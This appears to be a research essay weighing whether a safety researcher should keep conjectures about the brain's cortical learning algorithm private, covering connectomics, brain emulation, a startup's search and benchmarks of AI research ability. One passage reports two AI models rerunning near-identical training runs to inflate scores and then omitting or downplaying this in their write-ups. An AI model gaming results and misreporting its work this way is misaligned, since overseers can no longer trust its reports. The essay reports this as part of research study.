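The premises all concern brain-like AGI. In the 2023 essay, Byrnes expected rival approaches to plateau and people to end up with cortex-like learning algorithms regardless. In 2025 he wrote that language models would never reach superintelligence, whatever data, training or tools their developers added, again without giving his reasons. In the 2026 interview he said he had stopped talking of a plateau because chess programs, which keep getting better at chess, haven't plateaued either. His claim now is that language models will never match the human brain in certain respects.

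As of December 2026, language models have not plateaued in any ordinary sense. The best often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the leading companies' code, does a growing share of their research and has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Even early in the year, Byrnes said that the models' abilities would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand.

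His narrower claim is harder to test. Millions of humans left alone for thousands of years would invent language, science and a world economy, as humans in fact did, but he doesn't think millions of language models in a sealed box would do the same. A model can hold new ideas in its context window, the text it is processing, but most of its knowledge is in its weights, and he doubts it could keep adding sound new knowledge to them indefinitely. He allows that a model might reach a new mathematical concept when it has everything it needs, so a single proof, even of the Riemann hypothesis, wouldn't refute his claim.

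In a smaller example, Byrnes also said that if he spent a year inventing an odd programming language and kept it off the internet, a coding agent would probably be worse at using it than he would. He called this a guess, and the comparison favors him because he would have had a year with the language.

Byrnes's policy could fail even if his claim about the sealed box is right. A language model might transform the world, or do terrible damage, without being able to recreate civilization from nothing. In the interview he doubted that language models could wipe out humanity and then run the world by themselves. But when the host suggested that the missing ability might not be necessary for taking over the world, he had no strong opinion. In 2025 his example of something AI could not yet do was founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. One reader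 took this as a definition of AGI and objected that almost no human would meet it. Byrnes answered that it was only an example, and that he had chosen it because AI was so obviously far from doing it.

He wrote in a 2023 essay that if language models can reach superhuman AGI at all, he expects it to happen so soon that no other research program will matter. This implies that hiding the cortical algorithm would accomplish nothing if he is wrong about language models.

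In 2025, Greenblatt roughly guessed that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65 percent chance that language models will be the main route to it. He gave brain-like AGI less than half of the remaining probability, which implies a chance of less than 18 percent that the first AGI will be the kind Byrnes worries about. Greenblatt wasn't confident in the 65 percent figure, and Byrnes would put the chance of brain-like AGI far higher. Precautions against an unlikely disaster can still be worthwhile if they require little sacrifice, but progress in language models has weakened the case for this one since 2023.

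### Which premises call for silence

Someone who believes that humane motives need to be specified, and that too few capable people are working on them, has a good reason to study drives but can still publish everything about the cortex. Marblestone makes a similar case in his Asterisk essay. He wants large brain-mapping projects and new research groups to investigate how the brain trains itself, and his argument for them doesn't depend on knowledge of the cortex being dangerous.

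Silence requires three stronger assumptions: that the algorithm would give its owner powerful AI, that this AI would lack humane motives by default, and that a later arrival would be better. If any of these is false, withholding the algorithm gains nothing. Byrnes's estimate of where researchers work only makes delay look more urgent. The case for silence doesn't depend on it, because a leaked algorithm would be dangerous even if half of all neuroscientists switched to studying the hypothalamus tomorrow.

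In the essay, Byrnes argues about the order in which a whole field should make its discoveries. That argument supports keeping his own conjectures private only if his silence will affect when the field finds the algorithm.

The objection that language models may reach AGI first is also weaker against work on drives. If they do, this work would lose much of its purpose, but perhaps not all of it. Companies already use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training language models, so they also have to decide what to reward, and Byrnes's recent work on reward functions might still help them.

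## Telling capability knowledge from drive knowledge

An author who writes freely about drives but keeps quiet about learning has to sort each new idea into one category or the other. Many cases are easy. For example, an idea about what the neurons in layer 2 of the cortex calculate is about learning, while an idea about how a circuit in the hypothalamus produces compassion is about drives. For the harder cases, Byrnes's remarks over the years suggest three rules, which sometimes conflict.

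### Region, level and effect

The simplest rule is to sort ideas by brain region. The author withholds ideas about the cortex and the other parts that learn from scratch, and publishes ideas about the hypothalamus and brainstem.

Another rule sorts knowledge by level of description. The vision scientist David Marr held that explaining an information-processing system requires saying what it computes and why, what steps it follows, and what physical material carries them out. A shop till, for example, adds up prices. It might add them digit by digit, carrying as it goes, and it might use gears or a chip.

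When a reader trained in computational neuroscience asked Byrnes which network designs he would count as brain-like, he replied in Marr's terms that his series would stay mostly at the level of what the brain computes. He would say a lot about things like "what is the loss function" and much less about how the brain minimizes it. (A loss function scores a system's errors, much as a reward function scores its successes.) He thought safety depended a good deal on whether programmers train a network by giving it the right answers or by rewarding it, and much less on which of the reader's designs they used. By this rule, an author publishes what the learning aims at and withholds how it works.

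Byrnes most often asks whether an idea would do more to make AI powerful or to make it safe. In a 2026 discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he gave a stricter test, which is whether building AGI requires the idea. If it does, somebody is bound to publish the idea before AGI arrives, so a safety researcher who publishes it early gains little and may bring AGI closer. If it doesn't, the idea may never appear unless safety researchers look for it. He complained that colleagues often notice that alignment requires some idea, then publish it without noticing that AGI requires it too.

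Applied to six ideas, the rules give these answers:

| Idea | By region | By level | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What layer 2 of the cortex calculates, and how | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| How a compassion circuit works | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| A curiosity drive | Publish | Publish | Withhold |
| Inborn attention to faces and speech | Publish | Publish | Withhold |
| How dopamine changes what the brain has learned | Unclear | Withhold | Withhold |
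| The claim that the cortex is uniform | Withhold | Unclear | Unclear |

Marr's levels need some adjustment to fit what Byrnes does. A circuit in the hypothalamus also has a purpose, a series of steps and a physical form, and for compassion he wants to know all three. He is also willing to describe the purpose of the cortex. He told the same reader that an algorithm counts as brain-like mainly if it is "actor-critic model-based RL", which means reinforcement learning in a system that builds a model of the world, with one part that chooses actions and another that predicts how well things will turn out. So he publishes about reward at every level, but about learning only at the level of purpose. A builder who knows only that level still has most of the work to do, since Byrnes thinks the label covers something like a thousand different designs.

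### Drives that a builder needs

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the possible ingredients of a Steering Subsystem into three categories:

- Category A contains whatever a Steering Subsystem must do for the whole system to reach general intelligence. He suggests a curiosity drive, a drive to attend to people and language, and some of the signals that help set up the learning network.
- Category B contains everything else in a typical human's Steering Subsystem, such as social instincts, disgust, awe, hunger and fear of spiders.
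- Category C contains anything else a programmer might invent, such as a drive to design a better solar cell.

The ingredients in Category A do not fit a simple division between learning and drives. A learner that starts out knowing nothing has little reason to explore. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that a program pressing buttons at random hardly ever earns any, and researchers made progress partly by rewarding programs for finding something new. Byrnes assumes an AGI will need a similar drive early in training. Its makers could probably turn the drive off later, because a machine trying to invent a solar cell will have learned by then that looking for information helps.

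Curiosity alone might not be enough, because a curious machine could spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people. Newborn babies seem to have a brainstem mechanism that draws their attention to faces and speech sounds, and Byrnes expects an AGI to need something like it.

Both drives are inborn and belong to the Steering Subsystem, so an author who sorted by region or level would publish them, while one who sorted by effect would hesitate because a builder needs them. Byrnes discusses them openly, which does little harm if builders already know as much. Researchers in machine learning and psychology have written a good deal about curiosity, and Byrnes says that writing a program to recognize speech is trivial with today's tools. He thinks a competent researcher might get all of Category A right after a couple of tries, although he allows that it could be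 very hard. A sensible effect rule therefore has to count only what publication adds to existing knowledge. If builders had the learning algorithm but did not know what to make it attend to, a detailed account of the newborn's brainstem could be as dangerous as one of the cortex.

Byrnes puts social instincts in Category B because people whose instincts differ widely can all be intelligent. His examples include high-functioning sociopaths, people with autism or schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and mostly lacks negative social emotions. These cases are decent evidence that no single social instinct is essential, but weaker evidence that a mind with none would do as well, because each of these people still has some. Byrnes notes, for example, that sociopaths are more interested in manipulating people than toys. A child who didn't care about people at all might learn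 much less from them, and in that case some knowledge about social drives would help builders too.

Category C shows that knowledge about rewards isn't always protective either. Someone who invents a reward function that makes a machine much better at earning money has worked on the drive side of Byrnes's division but has still made AI more powerful. Byrnes expects programmers to choose rewards of this kind by default because they are easy to write.

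Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur and brain theorist whose work influenced Byrnes, starts from nearly the same division and reaches the opposite conclusion. As Byrnes paraphrases him, greed and the urge to survive come from the older parts of the brain, while a cortex by itself has no goals and is as harmless as a map. Hawkins therefore sees little danger in working out how the cortex learns. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. Its makers will have to add some source of motivation before it does anything, and Hawkins has little to say about what that should be. This seems right, but it also means that the danger comes from combining a cortex with a motivation, so an author who publishes work on only one of them is relying on what other people do with the other.

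### Dopamine and the uniform cortex

Most of the brain's dopamine cells are in the midbrain, part of the brainstem, but they act on the striatum and the cortex, so an author who sorts by region can't easily place them. Sorting by level works better because it separates how the brain calculates a reward from how the reward affects learning.

Even this separation is imperfect. According to the standard account from the 1990s, many dopamine cells signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. The animal learns this expectation, so anyone who fully explains the signal has to say something about learning. Byrnes did so in 2020, when he described how the brain might assign credit for a success among its ideas. He later told a reader that he would discuss the details of the cortical algorithm as little as he could, and admitted, "I haven't always done that in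 the past".

The claim that the cortex is uniform poses a different sort of problem. It contains no mechanism, but it could encourage a builder to look for a single algorithm. Bostrom calls the risk from this sort of publicity an "attention hazard", since it can arise even when the idea is already public.

Byrnes has continued to publicize the claim. In the 2026 edition of *My AGI safety research*, posted on December 4, he wrote that the secret of human intelligence is a "uniform-ish" learning algorithm centered on the cortex, and that it is more powerful than language models. He has reasons to publish this, since the idea is decades old, Hawkins and others have promoted it widely, and he can hardly warn people about brain-like AGI without saying why he thinks it is possible. But a researcher who believed him would know where to look for something better than a language model, so his warnings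 carry some of the risk of a race that worried him when he was working in his spare time.

### Connectomics as a test

Connectomics is harder to classify because a map of a whole brain includes both the cortex and the hypothalamus. Byrnes supports connectomics partly because he thinks the cortical part of the map would reveal little about the learning algorithm.

In an artificial network, the learning rule is part of a fairly short program, while what the network has learned is spread over billions of weights. An engineer who had only the finished weights could find out a lot about what the network has learned but much less about how it learned it. Byrnes thinks a wiring map of an adult cortex is mostly a record of trained parameters, like those weights. The map shows the brain at one moment, so it doesn't show how the brain changes as it learns.

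But a wiring map also shows which types of cell connect to which, and part of that pattern is inborn, so it belongs to the design of the learning system. Byrnes answers that other researchers have already measured such things. Thousands of small studies have examined the circuits that recur throughout the cortex, atlases record gene expression for the cell types in the mouse cortex, and the MICrONS project has mapped a cubic millimeter of it. He doubts that a map of the whole brain would show anything about a small column of cortex that researchers hadn't found long ago with a modest grant.

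This answer assumes that every area of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm, so that one well-studied cubic millimeter is a fair sample of the rest. If the areas differ in important ways, each newly mapped one could contain something useful to a builder. The argument that a map captures only a single moment is also limited, because researchers could map the brains of animals before and after they learned something. Comparing those maps might reveal a good deal about the learning rule.

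Byrnes's case is stronger for the hypothalamus and brainstem. In the 2026 discussion he estimated that they contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, including some that track loneliness. Researchers, typically graduate students in a handful of laboratories, carefully study about ten of these groups each year, so studying them all would take centuries. A wiring map could help researchers decide which groups to study first, though it wouldn't replace the studies or identify the cells responsible for compassion. Byrnes would like the map to include the chemical signals each cell sends and receives. He would also prefer a map of a human brain, because he suspects that the drives behind human social life differ in important ways even from a chimpanzee's.

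Byrnes's case applies to brain maps, but not to every way of looking at the brain. One commenter recalled that the most promising near-term methods for fine-grained imaging reach only the outer few millimeters or centimeters. They would show researchers a lot of cortex but hardly any of the structures that interest Byrnes. Another commenter replied that ultrasound might eventually reach individual neurons at any depth.

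Byrnes's original 2023 essay drew a reply from a software engineer in the Princeton laboratory that led the first wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain. The engineer agreed that connectomics might be most interesting outside the cortex but thought Byrnes's dates were too early. Byrnes had written that he was not crazy to hope for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s and whole human brains in the 2030s. Based on conversations with neuroscientist colleagues, the engineer thought that mapping a whole mouse brain in about a decade was already somewhat optimistic, and that primates would take a few decades. People still had to check the computer's tracing of each neuron by hand, and nobody knew how to scale up the imaging. Byrnes answered that he had described a hope, not a forecast, and that new methods of labeling neurons might remove much of the checking.

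If the engineer is right, the maps may come too late to help anyone design a safe reward function or build a brain-like AGI. The engineer also said that some researchers were already simulating the fly's brain from the new map, with some initial success. So people start building things from a wiring map as soon as they have one, at least when the brain is small.

The most concrete plan so far comes from an IFP essay by Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne, who want Congress to spend $150 million over five years on mapping five brains from small mammals with contrasting social instincts. They chose the prairie vole because it forms lasting pairs, and the naked mole-rat because it lives in unusually cooperative colonies. They think better methods could soon cut the cost of mapping a mouse brain from about $1 billion to nearer $30 million, partly by reducing manual checking. Payne leads a nonprofit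 that develops the mapping technology. Byrnes says he played some role in creating the essay.

Marblestone and Payne want the maps mainly for the reward circuits, which they hope AI laboratories will use as a model. But they also promise a wiring template for energy-efficient, brain-inspired chips, students trained in brain-inspired AI engineering, and a closing workshop with defense research agencies that would cover such spin-offs. All the data would be public, including the cortex, whereas an author sorting strictly by region would publish only the deep structures. Judged by its effects, the plan is good if Byrnes is right that the cortical data would add little.

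### Partial emulations

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes the opposing argument. Its author is almost certainly the safety researcher who posts as TsviBT, since the essay refers readers to TsviBT's notes for more on a disputed point. The essay covers connectomics only in part, because whole brain emulation requires more than a complete wiring map. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a project would also need to record the brain's activity and model the brain digitally.

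TsviBT would welcome a true emulation, one that stays faithful to the person even over long periods. That person could improve their own mind and then try to protect everyone else from dangerous AI. The problem arises before a true emulation is possible, because researchers will be able to reproduce some parts of the brain long before the rest. Some parts are easy to reach and measure, while others are deep, rare or slow to change. TsviBT calls the result a partial brain emulation, which may not think or speak. An accurate simulation of a single neuron over a long period would qualify if it captured part of what makes brains powerful.

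AI developers could then take the parts that work and use machine learning to fill in what is missing. Training is fairly good at finding a mechanism that does a job, but much worse at finding the one the human brain uses. Developers who rely on it would therefore get a more capable machine that is less and less like a person. TsviBT concludes that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great but solving 5 to 95 percent of them would be quite bad, and that a project that makes real progress will most likely end up in that range.

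A single secret project could avoid this in principle if it completed a human emulation before anyone else learned its methods. TsviBT thinks the work is too big and too slow to stay secret. Researchers could also try to copy a brain without understanding any of it. But anyone who can copy a whole brain can copy a piece of cortex. TsviBT also doubts that researchers could finish without shortcuts that require some understanding.

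Several people doubt that partial emulations would be worth pursuing. One commenter pointed out that researchers can read every number inside a language model and still have no theory of intelligence, so a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain might teach them no more. TsviBT answers that a developer wouldn't need a theory and could simply enlarge an emulated mouse cortex and train it. Byrnes thinks emulation without understanding is hopelessly impractical. He says the fastest modern computer couldn't run the 1972 video game Pong at normal speed if it had to simulate each transistor separately. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations, even simplified ones, are unlikely ever to compete with AI designed for the purpose.

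TsviBT grants that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience into AI so far, and attributes this to how little neuroscientists have worked out. That may be true, but it leaves the claim about AI developers mostly a forecast, with little historical support. The company Flourish is already looking for the brain's core algorithm, which is some evidence of demand.

Byrnes and TsviBT mostly agree about which part of the brain's workings is dangerous. An emulation that reproduced only the brain's fast electrical activity might match a person for 30 seconds or so, but it couldn't form lasting memories or new concepts. TsviBT thinks it would be about as useful as a present-day language model. Byrnes, too, worries much more about how a person figures out something new than about what the person already knows. He also accepts the essay's main point about projects that aim at a full human emulation.

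TsviBT and Byrnes disagree about connectomics. TsviBT believes only "a little bit" in the essay's exception for it, arguing that either the maps never lead to a true emulation, or they do and powerful partial emulations come first. When a commenter asked about a mapping project specifically for alignment, TsviBT answered that publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier. Byrnes objected that TsviBT was judging a broad category instead of asking what a given project would reveal and what people could do with it.

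### Who can be trusted to sort

TsviBT doubts that anyone can answer such questions reliably. Many people have said that they were speeding up AI a little in exchange for a lot of progress on safety, and the results have been bad. Research funders couldn't tell in advance which of them were wrong. TsviBT compares this to a used car lot that probably has a good deal somewhere, and says a buyer who can't tell which car it is should shop elsewhere.

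Byrnes calls this an overreaction. He thinks the weight given to hastening AGI should be "high but not infinite", and that people should examine each proposal skeptically. He says that under an absolute standard, nobody could publish any alignment work. His example is a paper TsviBT helped write on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. TsviBT agreed that the paper failed the standard and said that, in hindsight, it probably shouldn't have been published.

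But Byrnes also supplies some of the best evidence for distrusting an author's own judgment of what is safe. He says almost everyone he can think of who is trying to develop a more powerful kind of AI than language models describes the work in safety-sounding terms, such as "robustness" or "controllability". He thinks most of these people are sincere and have fooled themselves. He had just read a paper by a researcher who went through an AI safety training program and then returned to the kind of work Byrnes considers most dangerous, at a nonprofit nominally devoted to safety. An author who sorts ideas by their effects can make the same mistake, and Byrnes has no outside check on his own judgment. Sorting by brain region is cruder, but it leaves less room for self-deception, because anyone can see whether a paper is about the hypothalamus.

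TsviBT has a further objection that applies even if Byrnes sorts his ideas perfectly. TsviBT agrees that work on reward functions is probably safe to publish, but expects it to fail, partly for the same reason it is safe. A highly intelligent mind keeps changing as it learns, and its values have to survive those changes, a property called reflective stability. TsviBT thinks nobody will understand how values survive without studying how intelligence itself works, which is the subject Byrnes avoids in public. Byrnes answers that each generation hands the world to the next without solving this problem for its children, and that a machine with a good disposition might likewise make good decisions that nobody could predict. TsviBT replies that we can expect children to share our values because they are human, but a mind built from scratch lacks that head start. A machine with human social drives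 and an otherwise artificial mind would be somewhere between the two, and neither writer can yet say which it would resemble more.

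## Who else is looking for the cortical algorithm

Even if Byrnes keeps his conjectures private, other people can have the same ideas. How soon they do depends on how many are looking, how much money they have and, increasingly, how good AI systems are at research.

### The size of the field

The largest gathering of neuroscientists is the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience. The society's *Annual Meeting Attendance* lists 25,808 attendees in 2023. Of these, 20,638 came for the science, 43 percent of them students, and the rest were exhibitors, journalists, guests and the like. Total attendance fell to 22,359 in 2024, according to the society's *Annual Report FY 2025* (2025). Researchers submitted more than 11,000 abstracts for the 2025 meeting and then over 1,100 more in a late round, according to the society's *Message From the President*. Nearly three quarters of the scientists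 at the 2023 meeting came from the United States, so the worldwide field must be much larger than the attendance.

The BRAIN Initiative, the best-known American brain research program, pays largely for better tools to record and map the brain. Congress gave it $680 million in fiscal year 2023 but only $321 million in fiscal year 2025.

Hardly any of this work is a search for a learning algorithm. The society's events for journalists in 2024 covered topics such as pain, the immune system and the class of drugs that includes Ozempic. Marina Picciotto, the society's president that year, has studied the receptors that nicotine acts on for decades. She and her colleagues found that mice without one type of receptor had no motivation to seek out nicotine. In Byrnes's terms, that is closer to research on drives than on the cortex.

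Far fewer people propose algorithms for the cortex, and any estimate of their number is a guess. Byrnes mentions dozens of published theories about what the layers of the cortex do. If 30 to 60 such theories still have three to ten researchers each, that makes 90 to 600 people, equivalent to 0.4 to 3 percent of the scientists at the 2023 meeting. The estimate leaves out machine learning researchers, who might discover the same algorithm without thinking about the brain.

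A large brain-modeling project can add little to the search for the cortical algorithm. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a plan for a detailed digital model of the human brain, based on ten rounds of experiments. In the first round, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. One type of scanner records where in the brain activity occurs, and another records how it changes from moment to moment. The scientists plan to collect data for five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that questions remain about whether the model is feasible and how useful it would be. Even a successful model might predict an adult brain's responses without showing what learning rule produced them.

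### Theories and code that anyone can read

Jeff Hawkins, who sees little danger in working out how the cortex learns, publishes his group's work. His company Numenta put software based on its theory of the cortex online in 2013. In 2024 it started the Thousand Brains Project, which develops a learning system called Monty in public, and anyone can download the code.

The theory starts from cortical columns, narrow vertical groups of neurons that repeat across the cortex. Hawkins thinks each column learns models of whole objects by storing each feature it senses along with the feature's location on the object. A column that receives touch from one fingertip would learn that a mug has a curved side in one place and a rim in another. After a few touches, it could rule out most of the objects it has learned. Columns would then compare their remaining candidates and settle on one. Monty imitates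 this with software modules that store features at locations and vote on the object's identity.

Anyone who wants to build a brain-like AGI can therefore start from a detailed proposal with working code, both free. So far this hasn't produced anything close to AGI. Monty's published tests mostly involve recognizing household objects and their orientation. Perhaps the theory is wrong or incomplete, or perhaps cortex-like learning has to run on a much larger scale before it is as powerful as Byrnes believes. His own ideas might have had as little effect if he had published them, though that assumes they are no better than Hawkins's.

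Byrnes's example of something he wouldn't blog about was what the neurons in layer 2 calculate, and university researchers have published even on that. In *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity* (2025), Kevin Kermani Nejad, Paul Anastasiades and colleagues propose that layers 2 and 3 predict the next sensory input. In their model, these layers receive slightly old sensory input through layer 4 and combine it with context from elsewhere in the brain. Layer 5 receives the current input, and the difference between prediction and input drives the learning. The model's errors resembled the responses of neurons in mice whose expectations the experimenters had violated.

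This theory may be no better than the dozens before it, and only Byrnes knows whether it resembles his. But other people are clearly asking the same narrow question, and academics have a strong incentive to publish their answers because their careers depend on publishing.

The Astera Institute supports Byrnes, who avoids discussing the cortical algorithm in public. It has also paid for a laboratory called Obelisk, where people worked on the algorithm directly as part of a search for routes to AGI that draw on neuroscience.

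### Flourish

The largest known private investment in finding the brain's core algorithm is in a company called Flourish. It has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), which draws on a report in Wired. The $500 million is more than the BRAIN Initiative received in fiscal 2025. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of it. The other investors include Alphabet's venture arm GV, Lux Capital and the health care fund Catalio.

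Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded Flourish in 2025. Reardon had earlier played a key part in developing Internet Explorer and then co-founded CTRL-Labs, whose technology lets people control smart glasses by moving their hands. Meta bought CTRL-Labs in 2019.

Flourish says its aim is to save energy, and it hopes to cut AI's consumption by more than a factor of ten. By its figures, a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information. The company is setting up its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes, where it plans to study the cortical column, among other things. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. SiliconANGLE describes many plans but no results.

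A company could save a lot of energy without learning how the cortex learns, for instance by designing chips that move data less. But two of Flourish's other plans are closer to what Byrnes worries about. It wants to put a model that can learn continuously on consumer devices, and Byrnes doubts that language models could keep learning indefinitely. It is also developing a memory system that would reduce the data needed for training, and by Millidge's figures, people seem to learn far more from each example than machines do. If Flourish succeeded at both, it might have found much of what Byrnes thinks is missing.

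There is reason to doubt that Flourish will find the algorithm with electron microscopes. They show brain tissue in extremely fine detail, but the tissue is dead, and Byrnes thinks such maps reveal little about how the cortex learns. He also thinks mapping the cortex is fairly safe, but he would be wrong if Flourish found the algorithm this way. The company could afford to compare many brains before and after learning, which a university laboratory with an ordinary grant could not.

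Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the column is the right thing to study. In a 2005 paper subtitled "a structure without a function", Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams pointed out that some squirrel monkeys have a well-known kind of column in the visual cortex and others lack it, with no obvious effect on how they see. Even with a large budget, the European Union's Human Brain Project, which set out in 2013 to simulate a whole human brain, ended ten years later without having done so.

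It is unclear whether Flourish will publish what it finds. Reardon's previous company offers a little evidence. In 2025 he and his colleagues described its wristband technology in *Nature*, about six years after Meta bought the company. A company about to sell a product may be willing to explain how it works, but a general learning algorithm would be worth far more than a wristband, so its owner would have more reason to keep it secret.

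If Flourish found the idea Byrnes is withholding and kept it secret, his silence would still keep it from everyone else. But one of the organizations best able to use the idea would already have it, and Byrnes would have no way of knowing. The secret might not last, because employees change jobs. Flourish is also reportedly talking to a chipmaker about a processor that could run its model. Competitors who bought a device that learned as well as a person would at least know that such an algorithm existed.

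Flourish makes Byrnes's silence look less effective, because a well-funded company may find the idea without him. It also makes publishing look more dangerous, because the company can take promising ideas from blog posts about the cortex, test them in its own laboratory and tell nobody which ones worked. A few years ago, few readers of such posts could have done much with the ideas.

Other companies are trying to improve on today's AI without studying the brain so directly. SiliconANGLE mentions the startup Cartesia, whose models rely on mathematics engineers first used for space navigation, and Meta's JEPA architecture. If one of these learned as efficiently as a person, developers would need the cortical algorithm much less.

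### AI systems as searchers

An AI system could look for the learning rule the brain uses, which would mean making sense of a huge literature and choosing new animal experiments. It could also look for any rule that works as well as the brain's. That search needs only computers, because a program can score each candidate by how much it learns from a given amount of data.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to testing how long an unpublished idea stays undiscovered. Epoch AI, the research group where Owen and Bye work, chose a method that human researchers had recently invented, in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper describing this method. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, cut off its internet access and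 told it to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

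Both models also exaggerated. They reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their own reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the result. Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable's mentioned them only in passing. A company that set a thousand such agents to look for a brain-like learning rule would receive many reports of success, and people would have to check them all.

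Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding the human method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it, got several bad results and gave up. Neither matched the original, nor did the older Fable 5 when given the paper's text. Publication therefore seems to help an AI searcher, but less than one might expect, since carrying out an idea is also hard. But Astra is newer and more capable than Sol, so we can't tell how much of its better score came from knowing the answer.

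In 2026, two of the best models available failed to find an idea of ordinary size, though each used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is mildly reassuring for anyone withholding an idea, but the test covered only one idea, and a large company could afford a far longer search. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports the same conclusion with two case studies, and warns that most tests of AI researchers cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

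Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran a test of that narrower kind in *TasteVal*, and the models did much better. The test measured how well a model chooses experiments, not how well it writes code. The model proposed each experiment in words, a separate AI agent ran it and reported back, and the model decided what to try next. There were eight tasks, such as selecting training data, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

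The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus and $9,123 for a human, including salary. This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it would grow sixteenfold in a year.

The quality of models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months, improving more slowly than their speed at reaching good results. Speed matters more if a patient researcher would reach the withheld idea after enough ordinary experiments than if the idea requires a conceptual leap.

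Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the AI systems had invented anything. They had an AI model classify 540 of the final entries by originality. None contained a truly new component, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. The human entries contained no truly new components either, so the tasks may not have required invention. Of the human entries, 72 percent combined published methods in a new way, 20 percent followed existing recipes and 8 percent altered a published method. The better AI attempts also tended to be new combinations. If the cortical algorithm is a clever arrangement of parts already in the literature, AI systems may be well suited to finding it. Byrnes has said only that he hadn't seen some of his ideas in the literature, which could be true of a new part or a new arrangement.

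The models had a score that quickly and reliably measured how well they were doing, a large advantage that someone studying the brain would lack. When the researchers hid the score on four tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The best humans measured early on how much scores varied by luck and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving, but this matters less here because someone looking for the cortical algorithm has already picked one.

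To illustrate, they put their trend into an existing forecast of AI progress, which moved its median date for superintelligence from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that work on one graphics processor resembles work at a leading AI company. But if it were even roughly right, systems descended from language models could find the cortical algorithm, or make it unnecessary, before Flourish's five years were up. Such measurements also go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

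AI systems are further from finding the brain's actual rule, because that takes laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of real biology projects up to the point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. The agents had to choose the next step, and the researchers graded their answers against what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent, while the other three met 30 percent or less. The 20 tasks came from drug discovery and genomics, so they don't directly measure ability in neuroscience. An agent could also lose marks for a sensible step that the laboratory didn't take.

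The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Yet Reilly and colleagues found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents already had the relevant knowledge. If the same is true of neuroscience, AI systems may already have most of the facts they would need to work out how the cortex learns, and mainly lack a suggestion about where to look. A short conjecture on a blog could supply that suggestion, so Byrnes has more reason to be careful about hints than in 2020, when his readers were human.

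## How much delay one withheld idea can buy

The counterfactual delay from withholding an idea is how much later a technology arrives than it would have if the idea had been published. Suppose Byrnes has worked out something that a company needs to build brain-like AGI. If the company would finish in 2032 if he published it and in 2034 if he didn't, the delay is two years. If he is wrong, or nobody at the company would have read him, there is no delay. Nobody can observe the delay, because only one of the two histories happens, but a rough formula can show what it depends on.

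### A rough formula

Publishing an idea brings AGI closer only if the idea is correct and new, and only if somebody capable of building AGI reads it and uses it. The idea must also be a bottleneck. That is, the builders must have everything else they need, or be about to get it, and no other kind of AI must get there first. If all of this is true, silence delays AGI until independent rediscovery, when someone else finds the idea without the author's help. So:

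expected delay = chance correct × chance new × chance used × chance it is a bottleneck × expected wait for rediscovery

Each chance assumes that the conditions before it hold.

The wait depends on how many people are looking. If N researchers each have a small yearly chance r of finding the idea, the chance that at least one finds it in a given year is about N times r, and the average wait is about 1/(Nr) years. With 100 researchers and a yearly chance of 0.2 percent each, the average wait is five years. If 90 to 600 people are working on theories of the cortex, an average wait of five years means each has a yearly chance between 0.03 and 0.2 percent.

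The two cases below are illustrations with invented inputs. One assumes the idea is probably unimportant, and the other assumes it is quite likely to matter.

| Input | Modest case | Alarming case | Alarming ÷ modest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea is correct | 0.05 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Idea is new | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Capable builder reads and uses it | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Idea is a bottleneck | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
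| Wait for rediscovery | 3 years | 5 years | 1.7 |
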